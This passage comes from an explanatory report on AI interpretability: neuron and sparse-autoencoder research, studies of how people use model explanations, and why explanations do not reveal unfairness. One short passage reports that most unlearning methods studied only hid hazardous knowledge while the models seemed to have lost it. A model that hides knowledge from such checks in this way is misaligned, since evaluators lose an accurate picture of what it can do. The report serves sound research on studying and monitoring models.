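To check for cats, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in the row for cats and adds the results. If the text is about cats, this gives 1, while the same check for loans or cars gives −0.5, which the layer can ignore. If cats and cars appear together, their activations add up to −1 and 0, and the checks for cats and cars each give 0.5, a weaker but still correct signal. If all three concepts appear, both activations add up to 0 and none of the concepts can be detected. Superposition therefore works only when few of the concepts occur at once. A researcher who looked at neuron 1 alone would see it respond to all three.

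### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. It takes a layer's activations, *x*, and converts them into a much longer list of strengths, *f*, from which it computes a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where no strength can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, whose weight λ the researchers choose, pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few entries on the list are active at a time. Researchers call the entries features, although they are patterns inside the network and have nothing to do with input features such as income. With luck, each entry stands for one recognisable concept.

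Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One entry corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a summary of the research, entries like this respond to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images.

A sparse autoencoder is in effect a surrogate for a layer, so it can be unfaithful in the same way as other surrogates. Researchers can test this by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole computation would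 require autoencoders at many layers. The estimate is rough and applies to the autoencoders of 2024.

The usual score makes the loss look smaller. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers silence a layer, and is 2.2 when they use the autoencoder's reconstruction instead. The autoencoder scores 98% because it recovers 9.8 of the 10.0 points of added error. But on the standard logarithmic scale, the remaining 0.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next word about 18% less probability than it did with the original layer, which is a serious loss for a modern language model.

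Tracing how the pieces work together is also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 account of its methods, reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. The models in Young's test typically wrote much more than that, between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question.

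### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that did one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

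Cammarata had helped discover the standard example of superposition, a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The new essay says this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination. It attributes most apparent mixing to neurons that come to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

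In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Models and tools have improved since then, but the definition of success has also changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defended neurons in a different way, by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about the John who wrote a Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled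 cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

They read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words by estimating its average effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that noisy cases can corrupt this average. The lens could also miss a second concept, so the 1% figure is only as reliable as the lens.

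*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is good evidence that the descriptions mean something, but the task is easier than finding a rare neuron's activations in ordinary text. If a neuron were active in one passage out of 1,000, a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. The paper also accepts that some neurons really are mixed.

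The sharpest criticism concerns how many neurons a model uses. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. A larger model's computation therefore has more parts to read, however clean each part may be, although this does not refute Cammarata's claim about what single neurons do.

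### From readable neurons to a whole model

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and that they could control a model's behaviour on a grammar task with about 100 neurons. An investigator with a narrow question may therefore need to understand only a small part of the network.

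Explaining everything the model does is much harder. Describing 286,000 neurons in ten words each would take nearly three million words for a single token, and would still leave out how the neurons combine. Imagine a network for the toy loan rule with one neuron that detects high income and another that detects long residence. Both neurons are easy to understand, but their descriptions would be the same whether the bank required both conditions or accepted either one. Two yes-or-no neurons allow 16 different rules. Twenty allow as many as the twenty-feature loan model did, and almost none of those rules have a short explanation.

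Researchers who still hope for a full account argue that it is worth the effort. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that progress promises greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. Cammarata now considers the outlook far better than the field had feared. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is less convinced, and points out that the field's original aims included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description of a neuron based on the text that has activated it so far may not hold in situations unlike any in that text.

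Two of the largest research teams have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models for misbehaviour and finding its causes.

Researchers have had some success using neurons for these narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more informative about "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than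 remove it, even though the models did worse on questions about it afterwards. The neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden.

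## Whether people understand and use explanations

A neuron description, a SHAP chart or a decision tree is only useful if the people who read it understand it and act better as a result. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people, including fraud analysts, school staff and data scientists. Their studies measure four outcomes: whether people feel they understand a model, can predict its output, notice its errors, and make better decisions with its help.

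Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A loan officer who knows the toy loan rule can predict every decision it makes, but needs other information to tell which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer who spots a few errors may still make worse decisions overall by also overruling the model when it is right. An officer who has misread the rule may feel just as sure of understanding it.

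### Predicting what a model will do

Advocates of interpretable models assume that people understand them better than black boxes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on people who work in schools and in real estate. One set of models used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail. The other used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each set had two interpretable models, a decision tree and a linear regression, and two black boxes, a random forest with SHAP explanations and one without.

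Each study had 168 participants, and each person worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. Participants read an overview of each model, which included how important each feature was overall. For the interpretable model, they also saw its tree diagram or formula. With each model, they looked at one student or house and predicted the model's output. They then looked at another and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

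Bell and colleagues analysed 160 observations for each class of model on each dataset. They found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. On the student data, 147 of 160 people named the right feature for the black box, and 137 did so for the interpretable model. Participants also rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing on both datasets. In the student study, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula said they were confused, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the black box without SHAP.

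People who saw the decision tree did worst at naming the most important feature. Many picked the feature at the root of the tree, or one at the end of a branch, although the overview had shown how important each feature was. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the grade. Reading importance from the root is a natural mistake, because the root can depend on how someone happened to draw the tree. For the toy loan rule, a tree that starts with income makes exactly the same decisions as one that starts with residence.

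These results are not strong evidence that black boxes are equally easy to understand. Each person did each task only once per model, and anyone can guess, without knowing how the model works, that a student with poor grades will fail. People predicted the black box without SHAP best in the student study, but significantly worse than the tree in the housing study. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house. The results do show that publishing a tree or a formula is not enough to make people understand it.

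A larger experiment found a clear benefit from a very small model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 laypeople to estimate the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear model with two or eight features, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both models predicted the same price for every ordinary apartment in the test, so only the presentation differed. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

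People who saw the two weights were much better than everyone else at predicting the model's output. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. People may therefore also struggle to predict the output of GAMs with thirty curves.

### Noticing when it is wrong

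The apartment experiment also tested whether participants would catch a mistake by the model. Near the end, they saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. If transparency helps people catch errors, participants who could see the weight the model gave to bathrooms should have corrected the price most.

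People who saw the model's weights corrected its prediction for an invented apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. The invented apartment had no true price, but on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors.

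The researchers suggest that information overload and anchoring are the causes. With information overload, people who are busy with the weights fail to notice the odd combination of rooms. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price. People who could see the formula predicted its inflated output fairly well, then kept their own price close to it. People with the black box tended to assume that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed too low an output but gave a price that was closer to sensible.

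Transparency can still help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by reading the model's weights and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Someone who inspects a model in advance, with time and a reason to be suspicious, is better placed to notice a fault than someone who has to price twelve apartments in a row.

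Data scientists are the people most likely to inspect a model this way, and they often miss faults too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven of them examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a GAM and its plots, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that hinted at the faults, such as how age was related to income.

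| Fault in the data | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| The records date from 1994, so the model may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| For some high earners, the average age of 38 replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Education appears twice, in two different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Someone had cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

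The false ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. A GAM's age curve should expose this kind of fault, but most participants did not identify it. Nearly everyone found another fault, but anyone who knows the date of the records can see that one without a plot.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even though they had standard tutorials. Participants leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers gave them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced people were less prone to this. The study had no group working without the tools, so it cannot show that the plots made anyone worse at finding faults, and in some cases the plots did help. But an organisation should not assume that a model is sound because a data scientist has looked at its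 SHAP charts.

### Accepting good and bad advice

In many organisations a model recommends and a person decides. Older studies often found that explanations improved these joint decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and people with the AI's help 75%, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

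Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. The researchers paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as influential words highlighted using LIME.

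The AI's recommendations helped people, but adding explanations brought no measurable further benefit. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. This rose to 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and was 88% when the AI also highlighted words to explain its recommendation. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

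Such effects can cancel out in the average. When an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on its correct recommendations offsets a loss of about five points on its incorrect ones. A company that measured only overall accuracy would miss that its staff had become noticeably worse at catching errors, which matters most where errors are rare and serious.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on books. People may have relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

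Participants liked the explanations more than their own scores justified. On the logic questions, 45% found the AI's assistance helpful when it came with only a confidence figure. The share rose to 63% with explanations that also argued for a second answer when the AI was unsure. The two groups were almost equally accurate.

Of the explanations in these experiments, the logic explanations are the closest to what a chatbot produces. They were written arguments of one or two sentences, and one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every choice, including the wrong ones. Reading an argument for the AI's choice made people worse at rejecting its errors. A language model can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer. People can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, and its answers could expose a weak argument or add more persuasive ones. Bansal's participants could not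 ask questions, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

### Fraud analysts at work

Online workers may behave differently from professionals who do a task every day. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. A random forest gives each purchase a risk score, and the analysts handle purchases with scores in the uncertain middle range. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

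The analysts reviewed 500 real transactions under each of seven conditions. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the risk score, and in the last five conditions an explanation as well. Three of these five used genuine feature attributions. The other two were placebos that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

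| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 36% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | Similar to score alone |
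| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | Similar to score alone |

The risk score saved nearly half a minute per transaction. Adding a genuine explanation reduced that saving by six to sixteen seconds and did not improve the decisions. The analysts did no better with genuine explanations than with random ones. They felt most confident when using LIME and also lost the most revenue with it, although the differences in revenue could be due to chance.

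Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to assign different people to different conditions, so everyone went through the conditions in the same order. Practice may explain some of the gain in speed and confidence, but probably not all of the gain in confidence, because confidence fell again in the placebo conditions, which came last. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate effects. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and about 39% with genuine explanations, but each condition contained only roughly 75 frauds, because about 15% of transactions were fraudulent.

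An earlier experiment with the same analysts and retailer had reached the opposite conclusion. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) expected explanations to help analysts who distrusted or disagreed with the model, and they found that accuracy improved. But half the transactions in their sample were fraudulent, far more than the analysts see at work, and they counted every mistake equally, whatever the purchase was worth. When Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both problems, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that many favourable results from less realistic studies may not hold in the workplace.

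In 2026 a larger study led from the same fraud-detection company, Feedzai, again found that explanations raised people's confidence without improving their decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. The conditional version, which fills in missing features from similar people, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. If people would have felt strongly confident about half their decisions without an explanation, that increase would raise the share to about 61%.

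Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because people can feel surer without following the model more often. In the earlier fraud experiment, the extra confidence did not change how many cases analysts passed to senior colleagues. Still, a manager who asked the analysts whether the explanations helped would get a misleading answer. A developer who relied on technical scores would also be misled, since none of the standard measures of explanation quality that the researchers tested was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which developers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

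### What the studies show together

Pooled results are similar. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people given an AI's advice and an explanation did better on average than people with no help. But that gain includes the effect of the advice itself. In studies covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice produced only a small further gain on average.

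Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias, for example from selective reporting, tended to report larger benefits. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference by itself. This is evidence against the idea that researchers only need to replace SHAP charts with a better format.

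Most experiments give people little chance to learn, however. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study was a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no information about which decisions had been right. Only ten of the 74 included conditions in which people learned the outcomes. The results therefore mostly describe people who are new to a system. An underwriter who sees over time which loans go bad might learn when to distrust a model's explanations, but that feedback often takes years, and lenders never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

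### Why explanations fail their readers

Overload is the best supported cause. In the apartment study, the harm from seeing the weights largely disappeared when a message drew attention to the odd layout, as we would expect if people had failed to notice the layout. The student study by Bell and colleagues gives weaker evidence. People who felt confused were worse at predicting the output, but people who find a task hard will probably feel confused whatever is on the screen.

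A second cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The data scientists in Kaur's study trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available, which has nothing to do with whether a particular model is sound. But an explanation does not always raise confidence, and the fraud analysts gave random and irrelevant features low ratings and were no more confident after seeing them. Their confidence rose when the content looked sensible, which it can do whether or not the prediction is right. Legitimate customers and thieves may both order an expensive phone to a new address, so an attribution that highlights the address is equally plausible for both.

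Many explanations also require statistical knowledge that their readers lack. Few people would guess from a bar chart that a SHAP value depends on a comparison group. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands a SHAP output to a rejected applicant with no technical training. They consider an explanation good only if it fits what its recipient already believes and wants to know. That is a sensible aim, but an explanation tailored too closely to people's beliefs will not show them when those beliefs are wrong.

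Knowledge of the subject also lets people check the model's answer for themselves. Anyone who can read a book review can see when the AI has misjudged it. A loan officer who sees "short residence: −0.45" has no comparable way to check whether the applicant will repay. Although the explanation accurately describes what the model did, it doesn't help the officer judge whether the model was right.

### Lay users and experts

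Expertise helps with some of these problems. The more experienced data scientists in Kaur's study were harder to fool with nonsense, and the professional fraud analysts recognised the placebos as poor information. Neither result shows that explanations help experts make better decisions. In the 2026 fraud study, professional analysts spent about 12% less time on a typical case than other participants, but they were not significantly more accurate or confident.

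Few people are also expert in both statistics and the task. The data scientists could in principle understand a SHAP plot, but they might not know that a retailer's customers often send gifts to new addresses. A fraud analyst knows that but may not know what a Shapley value is. In *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) distinguish four kinds of user in public services: the developers, the officials who approve or audit a system, the staff who act on its predictions, and the people those actions affect. They argue that researchers should design an explanation for one kind of user and one decision, then test it on those users with real data. Researchers developed most methods with only a general goal in mind, such as transparency.

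### Remedies and where they worked

A warning about unusual cases has the best experimental support. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly chose some of 800 people to see a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it corrected the model's inflated price more than those who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who got the warning, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between those who saw the model's weights and those who did not. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would misprice. A bank would need software to flag unusual applicants, and that software would miss the model's errors on applicants who look ordinary.

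Asking people for their own answer before they see the model's also looks promising. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that a model existed, then revised their prices after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's errors about as well as those who did not, probably because they had already noticed the three bathrooms when they made their own estimates. But everyone in that experiment estimated first, so the evidence comes from a comparison with the earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways. Estimating first also takes time, and saving time was the model's main benefit for the fraud analysts.

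Bansal and colleagues tried adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw an explanation of only the recommended answer. When it was low, they also saw the case for the second most likely answer. This made people less inclined to follow the AI's doubtful recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not produce a significant gain either. Displaying the AI's confidence worked as well as any of the explanations and takes less work, provided that the developers have checked the displayed confidence against how often the AI is right.

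Fitting the explanation to the task has helped people answer questions about a model. In Bell's study, the linear formula was good for finding the most important feature, because its weights apply to the whole model. It was poor for predicting the model's output for one house, because people had to combine all the weights with that house's details. People made the best predictions for individual houses with SHAP, but not for individual students. These tasks tested knowledge of the model, and fitting the explanation to the task better might not lead to better decisions.

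The fraud analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions. They also suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that they could find the relevant details without scanning the whole transaction. They would still judge the transaction from its details, so the explanation would not need to persuade them. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test this idea, but they could test it with the same measures of time and lost revenue.

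## Why an explanation does not show whether a model is fair

The toy loan model approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B, because long residence is twice as common in A. When it rejects a high earner with a short residence, SHAP gives +0.15 to income and −0.45 to residence.

Suppose a second bank uses the same model, but 60% of its applicants in each group have a long residence, and the model approves 30% of each group. The rejected high earner still gets +0.15 and −0.45, because SHAP compares the applicant with the whole population, and at both banks half the population has a high income and 60% has a long residence. Every other applicant's attributions also stay the same, so an auditor who collected the explanation of every decision would have identical sets of explanations from the two banks.

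Explanations of individual decisions therefore do not show how approval rates differ between groups. The exact rule does not show this either, because both banks use the same one. If 60% of all applicants have a long residence and the groups are equally large, the approval gap could be anything from 40 points in favour of A to 40 points in favour of B. To find the gap, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group and can then count the approvals in each.

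Explanation tools offer little help in finding unfairness, although people often expect explanations to reveal it. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability also discuss fairness. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) checked four tools, including LIME, against a list of features that would help someone find bias. None could show how a trait the user had marked as sensitive affected the model, and only one included any measure of the whole model's fairness.

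### When a gap is unjust

Whether the first bank's 20-point gap is unjust to group B depends partly on whether length of residence predicts repayment. Suppose that 90% of high earners with a long residence and 40% of low earners would repay. The table shows two possibilities for high earners with a short residence.

| | Short residence signals risk | Short residence makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
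| High earners with a short residence who would repay | 40% | 90% |
| Good borrowers in group A whom the model rejects | 40% | 45% |
| Good borrowers in group B whom the model rejects | 64% | 72% |

In the first case, everyone the model rejects has only a 40% chance of repaying. The error rates are unequal, but the bank can argue that it holds both groups to the same standard of risk. In the second case, the model rejects high earners who are as reliable as the people it approves. These rejected high earners make up 30% of group B but only 10% of group A. The bank could drop residence from the rule and approve half of each group. It would then reject 31% of the good borrowers in both groups and make more accurate decisions.

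SHAP gives the same attributions in both cases because it uses the model's outputs, not the repayment records. Training on good records should stop a model from penalising a harmless feature, but the records may be old or biased. Even if short residence signals risk, people may disagree about whether a lender should count it, for example if members of group B move often because landlords discriminate against them.

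### Proxy features

The loan model has a 20-point gap even though group membership is not an input, because residence acts as a proxy for it. Guessing that all applicants with long residence belong to group A and all those with short residence to group B would be right 70% of the time. Real application forms have many such proxies, and a model can combine several weak ones into a strong one.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined four datasets that fairness researchers often use. In all four, they could predict people's race or sex from the other features much better than by chance. They then removed the features that acted as proxies for race or sex from two of the datasets. In records of law students, the features that carried no information about race were so uninformative that every model made the same prediction for everyone.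 In hospital records, ten features that barely revealed a patient's sex were still enough to predict deaths fairly well. The loss of accuracy from removing proxies can thus be small or nearly total, depending on the data.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, show that a model's predictions can stay almost the same after it stops using a protected trait directly. Their model predicted which American adults earned more than $50,000, and its predictions had a gap of 19.3 percentage points between the sexes. After they retrained it so that sex had no effect on the output, the gap was still 18.4 points, and the new model agreed with the old one on more than 98% of test cases. The attribution for sex fell to zero, while those for marital status and relationship rose. The relationship field includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it often reveals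 a person's sex.

The explanation that assigned zero to sex was faithful, because the model no longer used that input, but it would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence of equal results. A developer can also make a discriminatory model's explanations show no sign of discrimination.

A large attribution for sex can mislead in the opposite direction. Begley and colleagues also corrected the original model, which did not use sex and had an 18-point gap between its results for the two sexes. The corrected model used sex and relationship to offset the effect of marital status, and its results for the two sexes were nearly equal.

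### When explanations fit one group better

An unfaithful explanation may also make most of its errors on one group. The surrogate "approve if income is high" agrees with the loan model on 80% of all applicants, but on 90% of group A and only 70% of group B. Because the surrogate approves half of each group, an auditor who examined it instead of the model would conclude that there was no gap in approval rates.

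Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each wrong approval by the surrogate counts as +1, each wrong rejection as −1 and each correct answer as 0, then the difference between the two groups' average scores equals the amount by which the surrogate misstates the approval gap. Here the averages are 0.1 for group A and 0.3 for group B, so the surrogate misses the entire 20-point gap.

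They also measured whether LIME, a GAM or a decision tree imitated a neural network less faithfully for some groups than for others. The figures are the differences between groups in the percentage of cases where the imitation and the network agreed.

| Prediction and groups | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 20.6 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 12.2 points | 7.3 points | 7.4 points |
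| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

The bar-exam row gives the average difference between pairs of groups because those data have five racial groups. In the group with the lowest agreement between LIME and the black box, agreement was 21.4 points below the overall average. The differences were much smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, a simpler model that LIME's linear formulas can approximate more easily. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest.

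SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a subset of features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps shrank on three of the four datasets when the researchers gave extra weight to the cases its formulas got wrong. Training decision trees on equal numbers from each group made little consistent difference.

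A large gap in agreement does not always distort a fairness audit. On the income data, LIME's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out within each sex, and its average error differed by only 0.8 points between women and men. Comparing LIME's average scores for the two sexes would therefore have given nearly the right gap, even though its explanations were worse for one sex than for the other.

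The effect on people's decisions is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer and estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. But they took key assumptions from Bansal's experiments, in which people did quite different tasks, so the estimate is little more than an illustration.

### How simplifying a model can hurt a disadvantaged group

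An interpretable model avoids unfaithful explanations, but simplifying a model can create unfairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove this for models that simplify by grouping people together. A short decision tree does this by giving everyone who reaches the same leaf that leaf's average score. In their example, a college stops reading admissions essays, so disadvantaged students who write excellent ones lose a way to show their ability.

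They assume that a person's true qualifications depend on features such as income and residence, not on group membership. They also assume that the better a set of features is, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it. They judge a rule by the average qualifications of the people it admits and by the disadvantaged group's share of those admitted.

In the loan example, suppose there are 100 high earners, 50 from each group. Forty people in group A and 20 in group B are long-term residents. Long-term residents have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. The bank has money for 60 loans.

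| How the bank chooses | Borrowers expected to repay | Loans to group B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring residence | 74% | 30 |
| Group B's 20 long residents first, then at random | 77% | 35 |
| Long residents only | 90% | 20 |

The first rule is the simplest, but the second does better on both measures. Because the first rule ignores residence, it does not distinguish the 20 most reliable applicants in group B from everyone else. Identifying them gives the bank better borrowers and group B more loans.

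Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every rule that is simple in their sense allows some improvement of this kind. If a leaf contains members of both groups, the bank can either move the leaf's best-qualified disadvantaged members up the ranking or move its least-qualified advantaged members down. In the harder case, every leaf that combines people with different qualifications contains only one group. Some advantaged applicants must then rank above disadvantaged applicants with identical features, and correcting this improves both measures. The new rule is at least as good however many people the bank accepts, and better on both measures for some numbers.

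The paper's second result is that ignoring where applicants live can give a bank a reason to discriminate. A bank that knows applicants' residence gains nothing from also knowing their group. But averaged over residence, high earners in group A have an 82% chance of repaying, and those in group B have a 66% chance. A bank that ignores residence and has money for 50 loans would therefore get more repayments by lending only to group A, even though group membership itself has no effect on repayment.

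Group membership can even predict who is qualified better than any single credential can. Suppose a job requires at least two of three credentials. Each member of the advantaged group has a 90% chance of holding any one of them, and each member of the disadvantaged group has a 10% chance. An employer who wants to hire half the applicants, but can check only one fact about each, will hire more qualified people by checking their group. About 97% of the people hired that way would be qualified, compared with 91% of those hired for holding one particular credential.

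Something similar may happen in real hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see the records used race as a substitute.

None of this proves that a complex model is fairer than a simple one. In the loan table, the exact rule gives group B the fewest loans, fewer than random selection would. The rule that improves on the simple one by both measures explicitly uses group membership, which is often illegal when the groups are races or sexes. The assumption about disadvantage is also strong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct an example in which the advantaged group is better qualified on average but the results fail, because the other group is better qualified once one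 of the features is known.

The theorem also does not cover linear models, which can give a different score to every combination of features, so it does not show that a GAM with thirty curves would be unfair. It applies most directly to short trees and rule lists, whose makers should check which people their models group together.

### How people judge fairness from explanations

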